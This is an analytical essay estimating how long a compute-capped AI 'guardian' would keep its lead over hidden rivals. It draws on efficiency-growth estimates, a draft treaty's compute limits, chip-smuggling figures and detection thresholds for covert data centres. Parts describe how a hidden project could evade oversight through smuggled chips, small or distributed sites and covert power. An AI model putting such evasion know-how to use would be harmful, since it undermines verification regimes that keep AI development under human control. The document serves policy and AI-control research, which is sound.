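The date has passed, but nobody appears to have published the outcome. Scher expected the index to change its mix of tests over time, and a score of 65 on a revised index would not be comparable to a 65 in 2025. Scoring the forecasts fairly would require running the newest small models on the 2025 version.

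Even a clear result would have done little to distinguish between Scher's range and the critic's. A g of 60 over that year would have given about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is within both ranges. A g of 3 would have given about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within Scher's range and only slightly outside the critic's.

### Prices and the newest estimates

The falling price of using AI offers a partial check on these rates. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) tracked the cost of running models on science, mathematics and software engineering tests between April 2024 and October 2025. The cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

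Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and from competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Any company can offer to run such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They then adjusted for falling hardware prices, which left an efficiency gain of about 3× per year.

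This measures inference, not training, so it can't be used as the value of g. But Scher takes the slower fall in inference costs as a small reason to doubt rates of 20 to 60.

Costs may also fall faster for more capable models. On the science test, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold for the lowest. If training compute followed the same pattern, a guardian near the frontier would lose its lead sooner than the average rates imply. But in the capability bands of Ho and colleagues (2025), training compute fell only about twofold a year in the two highest bands and fell fastest in lower ones. Each band has so few models that neither pattern is a good basis for adjusting g.

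The most recent estimate is from October 2026. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI research could accelerate itself without any more chips, which depends on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run. The paper combines four earlier estimates:

- 3.2 a year for running open-weight models on the science test;
- 2.7 for pre-training language models, from the 2024 study;
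- 2.5 for training programs to classify images;
- 1.1 for the part of the gains in language models that does not depend on the size of the training run.

The combined figure is 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. It is a new calculation but adds no new measurements, since none of the four uses data from after November 2025. It also leaves out all the fast catch-up estimates, and the figure of 1.1 is meant to cover only part of the gains. It is therefore weak evidence against a higher g for a guardian. Tadepalli notes that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, and finds that this uncertainty matters more to the paper's conclusion than all its other inputs combined.

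Other work from the second half of 2026 also relies on earlier measurements. In August, Barnett took the range of 3 to 60 from studies published between 2024 and February 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, includes no new estimate of the yearly factor after February.

### A low, a middle and a high rate

The main estimates and their halving times are below. Some of the ranges are confidence intervals, some are personal judgements, and some show the spread between separate calculations.

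| Estimate | Data | g | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 | 8.4 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 1.9–37 | 6.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Combined tests, models up to 2025 | 6 | 1–50 | 4.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), cheapest model | Same | 10 | 2–400 | 3.6 months |
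| Scher, median | Test index, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2–30,000 | 3 months |
| Scher, weighted mean | Same | 57 | 2–30,000 | 2.1 months |
| Scher, own forecast | Judgement, December 2025 | 20 | 2–200 | 2.8 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Judgement, February 2026 | 10 | 2–50 | 3.6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running costs, 2024–2025 | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 | 7.1 months |
| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 | 9 months |

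No single number does justice to these results, so a designer should work with several. Reasonable choices are 3, 10 and 60.

More studies support the low rate of 3 than any other, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, compares three well-known figures, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. They are a 2024 estimate for pre-training, the fall in running costs, and a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, though not necessarily in that order. None of them measures how fast latecomers catch up when post-training is included. Eli Lifland found in *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* that most measured rates lay between 2.5 and 3.5, but chose 6.3 as a best guess.

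Another reason not to rely on 3 is that a low rate is an optimistic assumption for a guardian, because slower progress makes the cap last longer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 3 as a conservative figure for forecasting AI progress, where a low rate helps avoid exaggerating what AI will soon be able to do, but it also cites a newer estimate of 6. The low rate is still useful for showing how long a cap might last if progress is slow.

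The middle rate of 10 is the best guess that Anson Ho, a lead researcher on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, gives in the newsletter post from Epoch AI. His estimate counts all training compute, including post-training, and has an 80% range of 2 to 50. Several other results are close to 10, including the median of 10 from the capability bands, the 9 from the longest reliable line in Scher's data and the critic's forecast of 13.

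Ho also gives a reason to be wary of extending this rate over many years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency rose 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, and their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Better training data may account for much of the difference, along with gains that appear only in large training runs.

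The high rate of 60 is close to Scher's weighted mean and slightly above the top of Ho's range. The evidence that it could last is weak, since the steepest trend lines cover a year or less. Three years at this rate would cut the compute needed by a factor of 216,000, and no study has observed a reduction near that size. Still, both Scher's forecast and the critic's allowed for a single year at about this rate, and it could last longer if AI took over much of AI research.

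The overseers should judge a cap mainly by how it performs at a rate of 10, and use a rate of 60 to estimate how little time they might have to react. A cap that is adequate only at a rate of 3 depends on progress being slower than most of the evidence on catch-up suggests.

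## Checking whether the gains reach a small project

Most of the evidence for a yearly factor near 10 comes from models that well-funded companies trained with around 10²³ FLOP or more. The rival in the worked example has five H100 chips for five weeks, or about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Applying the same g to that rival makes sense only if a small run gains as much from better methods as a large one, and if a small group can get what those methods require.

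### Gains that grow with the size of the run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the efficiency gains in language models came from. The 2024 study behind the usual figure of a threefold gain each year implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but nobody had traced that total to particular inventions.

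Gundlach and colleagues began with a very small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones. After each swap they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. No single component made more than a fourfold difference, and the effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four improvements predicts a 3.4-fold gain, but undoing all four together increased the compute needed by a factor of only 1.3. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the Model T, which would make the modern engine look like a bigger advance than it was.

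Small improvements could not explain the total, so they compared whole designs at different sizes. The older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one word at a time and which transformers largely replaced after 2017. They trained both kinds at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

L = 1.9 + A / Fᵃ

Here L is the loss, F is the training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain however much compute anyone used. For the transformer, A is 86.2 and the exponent a is 0.093. For the LSTM they are 39.7 and 0.067. The transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer that used F operations:

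advantage = constant × F^0.39

The exponent 0.39 is 0.093 / 0.067 − 1. The transformer's advantage is therefore scale-dependent. It grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the size of the run, so a run a thousand times smaller gets only about a fifteenth of the advantage.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other large gain that depends on scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Two years later, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that large models needed much more data than the rule recommended. Correcting the rule makes little difference at around 10²⁰ FLOP, but it cuts the compute needed by roughly a factor of ten in the largest training runs that Gundlach and colleagues consider.

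| Size of the run | Gain over an LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.3 | Experiment |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 26 | Experiment |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155 | Extrapolation, with other innovations added |
| 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 21,400 | Extrapolation, with other innovations added |

At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for a factor of about 8,500, and everything else for a factor of 2.5.

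Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses the last two rows to compare two kinds of developer. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months (3.5× per year) for developers whose runs kept growing, but only about every 13 months (1.9× per year) for those who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Even 1.9 may be too high for a rival of the guardian, because nearly all of it comes from the switch to transformers. The guardian's designers would presumably have used the best methods of their day, and the rival's initial shortfall, C/K, already takes those methods into account. Only later discoveries can reduce it. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of starting point matters, using a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same modern methods. These models become 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage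 over ordinary transformers stays at twofold.

A guardian that stops large training runs elsewhere might also make new scale-dependent methods harder to find. Forethought argues that such methods are easier to notice in large runs, where even a clumsy version clearly beats the old approach. In a small run, the same method could look no better than a well-tuned older one.

This protection weakens if the hidden project grows. With an innovation like the transformer, a project that doubled its compute would also get more out of each operation, so the doubling would have the same effect as a 2.6-fold increase. The lifetime formula treats g and h as independent, so it would then overstate how long the cap lasts.

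### Doubts about the extrapolation

Epoch AI's Anson Ho takes the result seriously in the newsletter post that gives 10 as a best guess for g, but he warns against relying too much on one paper. The paper's experiments ran from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stopped short of 10¹⁷. Conclusions about runs of 10²³ FLOP therefore require extending the curves by at least five orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether they keep the same slope that far.

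A small error in the slope would greatly change the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain up to 2023 then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Their central estimate was 3,360-fold, revised from 6,930-fold in an earlier version of the paper. When they did not fix the curves at that point, the gain ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

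The LSTMs may also have performed worse than they could have. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers, and few made the same effort for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope.

Other evidence suggests the paper understates how much scale matters. It treats the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as a constant twofold. Forethought cites estimates of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP from one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP from another, and in both studies the gain grows with compute.

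The same may be true of the training that teaches models to reason, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, and Forethought cites work in which small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Forethought thinks such training probably depends on scale but says there is no conclusive evidence. A hidden project might avoid the problem by downloading a capable model and doing only this final stage of training itself.

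Scale-dependence is a stronger objection to some estimates of g than to others. The statistical models mostly assume that a gain is the same at every size, so their estimates of gains from better methods can include the effects of growing budgets. Tracking the model that needed the least compute to reach a given capability comes closer to what a rival has to do, but even those training runs were large for a hidden project. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the low-compute models in Scher's analysis, took 130 times the compute available to the rival in the worked example.

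### Better data helps small runs

Many of the measured gains may come from better training data, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and these gains could reach small projects more easily. In Epoch AI's summary, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed, often artificial text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They spend enough on data that Surge AI, one supplier, had over $1 billion in revenue. Ho adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. However, Millidge sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, including new model designs and the methods that made training on checkable problems work.

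*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, tested this directly. The experimenters took a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

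At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplying the two gives 44-fold, but switching from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 cut compute only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. As with the components of the transformer, multiplying the separate gains overstates their combined effect.

The experimenters suspect that better data matters less for large models. A small model can store only a limited amount, so its developers have to choose its training text carefully. A large one can absorb mediocre text and still learn from the good parts, and strict filtering may leave it with too little training text. Forethought likewise cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute and hurt at high compute. If so, better data, unlike the transformer, helps most at small scale, where the guardian's rivals are likely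 to be.

Anyone can download the collections in the experiment, so a hidden project could get these gains too. But most of the collections are selected from the same archive of web pages, and further selection can improve the data only up to a point. Specialist material written by paid experts could go on improving, but a small secret group would struggle to commission much of it without attracting attention.

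A program called nanochat offers another measure of progress in small runs. Training it costs $73 and gives about the same performance as OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware;
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms;
- 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the hardware;
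- 8-fold from better data.

These are guesses that fit the total. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, by 40-fold over seven years.

| Evidence from small runs | Total gain | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 2017–2025 (extrapolation) | 155 | 1.9 |
| nanochat against GPT-2, 2019–2026 (Byrnes's breakdown) | 40 | 1.7 |
| Recipes and data at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 (experiment) | 15 | 1.6 |

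At these rates, a shortfall of 1,000 would last 11 to 15 years, compared with 3 years at a g of 10. A designer might reasonably also run the calculation with a rate of 2, for a rival that trains its own model from scratch and has no stronger model to learn from.

Relying on that rate alone would be unwise. All three comparisons involve models far weaker than any that could threaten a guardian. They also leave out most of what developers now do after pre-training, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models alone was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Most importantly, a real project would look for a stronger model to copy.

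### Distillation needs a stronger model

In ordinary training, a model learns to predict each word of a text from the words before it, using only the word that actually came next as the answer. In distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model. The teacher can give the probability of every possible next word, so the student also learns which wrong answers were nearly right. If the student's developers can't see those probabilities, they can have the teacher write explanations, solutions or whole textbooks, and train the student on that synthetic data.

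DistilBERT, released in 2019, is an early example of how much this can reduce training compute. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, a language model Google had released in 2018, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That is a reduction of more than 30-fold within about a year, greater than the median estimates of g.

But the student's 3% does not include the compute used to train the teacher. If BERT took 100 units of compute, producing both models took 103. Studies of efficiency usually count only the student's 3 units, so they record a large gain even though creating the capability took far more compute. Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but does not produce capabilities beyond those of the best teacher.

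In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one reader argued that distillation is a one-time cost improvement, because there is nothing more to gain once every small model has a teacher. Byrnes replied that the cost of a given capability keeps falling because the teachers keep getting better. For example, a model with 40 billion parameters and a new teacher might match one with 100 billion parameters and an older teacher.

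If Byrnes is right, a guardian could stop much of that fall by keeping its outputs secret and holding other AI well below its own level. Secrecy alone would not be enough, because a model just below the cap would be nearly as useful a teacher as the guardian. Without new teachers, student models could still improve through better distillation methods, but they would lose the yearly gain from a stronger teacher.

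The guardian could not recall the open-weight models released before the cap. Copies of every one would remain on private computers, along with large collections of text that closed models had written. A designer should therefore assume that a hidden project starts with the best model ever published, and ask how much more training it would need to reach the guardian's level. Secrecy would help most if the guardian were far ahead of the best public model on the day the cap takes effect. It would achieve little if developers had published a model close to the guardian's level a month earlier.

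### A method that needs far less compute

So far the rival has been improving on existing methods. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that someone will find a quite different method that makes today's compute requirements irrelevant. Byrnes calls the result a "brain in a box in a basement".

Byrnes argues that because people can found and run companies or invent new sciences without a more intelligent being to guide them, some learning algorithm must be capable of it. Byrnes thinks most of this ability comes from the cortex, which repeats roughly the same structure throughout and starts with almost no built-in knowledge. The cortex's design also has to fit in the human genome, which is fairly small. Byrnes concludes that the algorithm is simple enough for researchers to discover, and that language models do not use it.

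In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could train and run a human-level AI, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Byrnes estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion connections but stores at most 100 billion bits of learned information, or about 12 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of a good gaming chip.

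Progress would then be sudden. Byrnes expects the new method to look unimpressive until shortly before it works, and then to need perhaps 30 person-years of research or less to reach superintelligence. The change could take from zero to two years. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford the method.

For a capped guardian, such a discovery could erase the whole lead at once. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the compute the rival in the worked example already has. The yearly factor g describes a steady decline, so it is better to treat a sudden drop like this as a separate risk. If the chance of such a discovery were 5% a year, a cap that would otherwise last 6.3 years would have about a 28% chance of failing early. The 5% is arbitrary, and nobody has a good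 way to estimate the real chance.

One critic of *Foom & Doom 1* calculated that storing each of the brain's 100 trillion connections as a single byte would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times more than a gaming chip can hold. This disagreement is about how much of the brain's wiring carries learned information. Other critics doubted that the brain is simple, or saw no reason to expect neuroscience to explain it within ten years after failing to for so long.

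Several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well as it does, but not much better. That could mean that they are all close to a limit and most further gains have to come from scale, or that they share a weakness because they are all variations on the same approach.

A more sympathetic reply gave a less extreme estimate of very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP for the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. That much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. On that estimate, an algorithm as efficient as the brain would need a twentieth of the compute that trained the guardian in the worked example. The rival would still have only a fiftieth of the compute it needed, and at a g of 10 it would close that gap in 1.7 years.

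Part of the debate is about what to conclude from the fact that humans learn from far less data than machines. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles of data. A June 2026 essay, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, questions whether this shows that much better algorithms remain to be found. Byrnes agreed that the comparison is unfair, since the teenager also has years of experience of the world, but denied relying on it.

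Byrnes's 2026 essay on language models adds some indirect evidence. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the settings needed to train it well, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or by about 30% a year. Byrnes takes this as a sign that researchers soon get close to the best a method can do with the available data and hardware. If so, large gains would come from changing the method, and a new method would reach its full strength quickly.

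The estimate is open to dispute. Byrnes has no experience training language models, and had already raised the estimate from a range of 3 to 5 after readers objected. One commenter listed more than a dozen innovations in recent Chinese models that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* had not tested, including a training procedure called Muon that may contribute a factor of two by itself. One of the paper's researchers replied that these innovations came after the period it covers. Another commenter thought experiments on such small models could easily miss gains that appear only in large ones.

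Even if the estimate is right, the history of one method is little help in judging whether another exists that needs far less compute to train. Byrnes calls the analogy fairly weak evidence. It supports expecting the guardian's lead to erode slowly while rivals keep using transformers, but with a small but real chance that the cap fails without much warning. The guardian would have to watch for unusual research on small computers as well as for large purchases of chips.

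### How quickly others catch up in practice

Developers who publish their models have stayed close behind those who don't. Open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models overall in May 2026. In October 2026, they were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which matter more for a project trying to evade or attack a guardian. In 2025, a model that could run on one gaming chip performed about as well as the best models from six to twelve months earlier.

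These lags seem to suggest a capped guardian would stay ahead for less than a year. But they apply to companies with large budgets and many chips, which can recruit openly and learn from competitors' products. The figure for gaming chips is for running a finished model, not training one. Someone else first had to pay to train the model and then give it away.

A lag in months also can't be converted into a value of g, because a company that catches up in four months may have used a tenth of the leader's compute or the same amount. The lags are most useful for estimating how soon a hidden project could download a model with a given capability while publication is still legal. If the guardian stopped the publication of strong models, the project would have to train its own.

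Capable groups sometimes take much longer to catch up when they have to train their own models. In the discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a commenter compared DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two families of open models from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. The later models needed about ten times as much compute as Gopher to reach the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. If everyone had shared in gains of just threefold a year, they should have needed only about a ninth as much as Gopher.

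The commenter took this as evidence of better algorithms at DeepMind. Byrnes thought better data was at least as likely, since Gopher's developers had about 2.1 terabytes of text from books, around 20 times as much as the others. Either way, two competent outside teams still lacked the advantage after two years. The comparison covers a single test, and Pythia's developers were building a research tool, not trying to get the highest score. Still, both teams worked in the open with far more computing power than five chips, and a secret group would probably find it harder to get the same data and expertise.

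## Estimating what a hidden project can muster

The lifetime formula also needs K, the training compute that a rival can use. So far the rival has had five H100 chips for five weeks, which keeps the arithmetic simple but doesn't represent any particular group. The limits in a draft treaty are a better starting point because they show how much computing power a group could legally keep with no inspector on site.

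### The limits in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. Its lead author, Aaron Scher, also produced the fast estimates of g. The agreement would rely on human inspectors rather than a guardian, but a guardian's overseers would also have to decide which projects are small enough to ignore.

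Under the draft:

- nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP;
- nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further;
- training runs above 10²² FLOP need approval and monitoring;
- any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a monitored facility.

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement also bans some AI research, to slow the efficiency gains that would otherwise make its limits obsolete.

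Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They limit training compute instead, and set the limit cautiously. In August 2025, models near the frontier took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train (about 3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3). Scher and colleagues did not expect models below the limit to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, but they wanted a margin for better algorithms.

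The stricter limit on further training applies to models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights (parameters) of many of them. A treaty could not stop people from running those models, but it might stop them from making large improvements. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP had so far seemed harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to use that much compute by accident.

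The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that this many chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a prohibited run would be possible but impractical. The rule would affect few hobbyists, because few individuals own that many chips. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, though they say it might have to fall to eight H100s.

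Other proposals are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four that specify a ban. One would prohibit training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and two would prohibit it only above 10²⁷, a thousand times the limit in the draft agreement. Of those two, one would require licences only for clusters above roughly 100 H100-equivalents, and the other only above roughly 1,000. The permitted size is therefore a policy choice, and a guardian's designers would need to know which rule applied.

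### Sixteen chips for a year

Consider a lone group that keeps to the limit of 16 H100s. As in the earlier example, each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, which is 40% of its maximum rate of about 10¹⁵. A year of training then gives

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

In a year, the cluster could perform a fifth of the computation that the draft agreement would prohibit, so the group would need five years to reach the ban. It would pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 18 days and the limit on further training of existing models in six months. Passing either would break the agreement, but the cluster is small enough that it would not be among the monitored facilities.

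Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed here. Their assumptions give about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year. At a g of 10, efficiency gains make up that difference in only about five months. However, both figures assume that the group puts the whole year's computing into one successful run and none into experiments or failed attempts.

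The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That is 2,500 times what the lone group could manage in a year. There have probably been larger runs by now, because training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a LessWrong post, gives a rough guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest runs of 2026, or 6,500 times the lone group's yearly total.

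The guardian in the worked example took only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the lone group starts with a 30-fold shortfall rather than a 1,000-fold one. A guardian as large as Grok 4 would have a much safer lead.

### A well-funded group with untracked chips

A richer group might have 1,600 H100-equivalents, a hundred times the permitted number. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $50 million. Smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would raise the cost to between $75 million and $100 million, excluding the building and electricity.

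This group could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Even without efficiency gains, it would pass the treaty's limit on new models in 18 days and match the guardian in the worked example in less than four months, so such a guardian would never have had a useful lead. Matching Grok 4 with 2025 methods would take the group 25 years.

The best evidence that someone could obtain so many chips unnoticed comes from smuggling to China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate was about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time.

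Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch discounted this total for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gave about 700,000.

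The assumed detection rate is largely a guess, based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the researchers allow for anything from 10% to 80%. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the newsletter ChinaTalk, were somewhat lower than Epoch AI's but overlap with it. They provide limited independent support, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Trade records are a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

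The smallest individual case involved six chips. In the largest, employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth, which Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases involved about 1,600 and 1,776 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the number the group imagined here would need. That number is a quarter of one per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate.

However, smuggled chips are not necessarily hard to find. The smugglers had to deceive American officials, but selling the chips inside China is legal. If China joined an agreement or cooperated with a guardian, its authorities could probably find many of the chips through dealers and buyers. The evidence shows that large numbers of chips can disappear from the manufacturer's records, but not that their owners could hide them from everyone.

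Public records give a rough idea of how many AI chips are unaccounted for worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million chips, of which it could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million. Locating chips is harder than identifying their owners, and Epoch AI's survey of large data centres located only 15% of the chips. But that survey used only public sources and covered the largest sites, so a government or a guardian with legal powers should do much better.

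### A secret state programme

A government can divert chips from its own companies or armed forces and keep inspectors out of military sites. The main limit on its programme may be the size of the largest site it could keep secret.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most facilities with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Scher and colleagues similarly expect a site with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and one with 10,000 to be probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

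The boundary at 10,000 is less certain than this agreement suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten take it mainly from one open study, in which a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. The boundary also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

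A large hidden project is easier to detect than a small one, partly because it uses more electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and notes that only about 500 data centres in the world draw more than 10 megawatts. But it adds that a state might be able to generate substantial power covertly. Investigators can also combine physical signs with information from staff and suppliers, and a large programme has more of both.

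At the same 40% utilisation, the three rivals compare as follows.

| Rival | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Share of the treaty's limit on new models | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone group | 16 | 2 × 10²³ | A fifth | 2,500 years |
| Well-funded group | 1,600 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times | 25 years |
| State programme, smaller | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 130 times | 4 years |
| State programme, larger | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1,300 times | 5 months |

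The larger state programme could therefore train a model on the scale of the biggest known run within months. A guardian trained at that scale would have no lead in training compute, whatever the value of g. The guardian's overseers would have to rely on finding the site or on the guardian's other advantages, such as its head start and its control of infrastructure.

Even 100,000 may not be the upper limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China working together could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If Epoch AI is right that 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, the missing 1.5% would have been about 330,000. A single programme that held them all could perform 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, eight times the total used to train Grok 4, but the missing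 chips would probably have many owners. The 98.5% estimate is also tentative, since *Additional research for Plan A* calls the group's modelling of covert projects a best guess and says that team members had different intuitions.

A project might also divide one training run among many smaller sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the growing success of such training as a challenge for inspectors, since a search for large buildings may miss it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more optimistic, concluding that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. That conclusion depends on governments putting the recommended monitoring in place, and MIRI has a stake in showing that the draft agreement would work because it wrote it. A guardian should estimate the total number of chips a rival could control,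 not just the largest site it could hide.

None of these studies covers a guardian with surveillance as extensive as Goertzel imagined for the Nanny. Such a guardian could presumably find smaller sites than human inspectors could, so the state programmes in the table are probably too large to stay hidden once it is working well. They are more realistic for its first months, while it is still looking for chips hidden before it took charge.

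### How fast a rival's compute could grow

The yearly growth in a rival's compute, h, depends mostly on whether the rival can still get new chips.

A few companies control the supply of advanced chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think authorities could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and could halt production if tracking failed. They consider a secret factory for such chips infeasible today. MIRI adds that chips wear out with use, so the stock of a country cut off from new ones would shrink. Under effective controls, h would therefore be close to 1, and eventually below it.

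Existing chips are harder to control. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. This makes most of the stock easy to find. But Barnett points out that the danger comes from the absolute number of untracked chips, and a small share of a very large stock may be enough for a big training run. Barnett also warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so delaying controls could greatly increase the stock a rival starts with.

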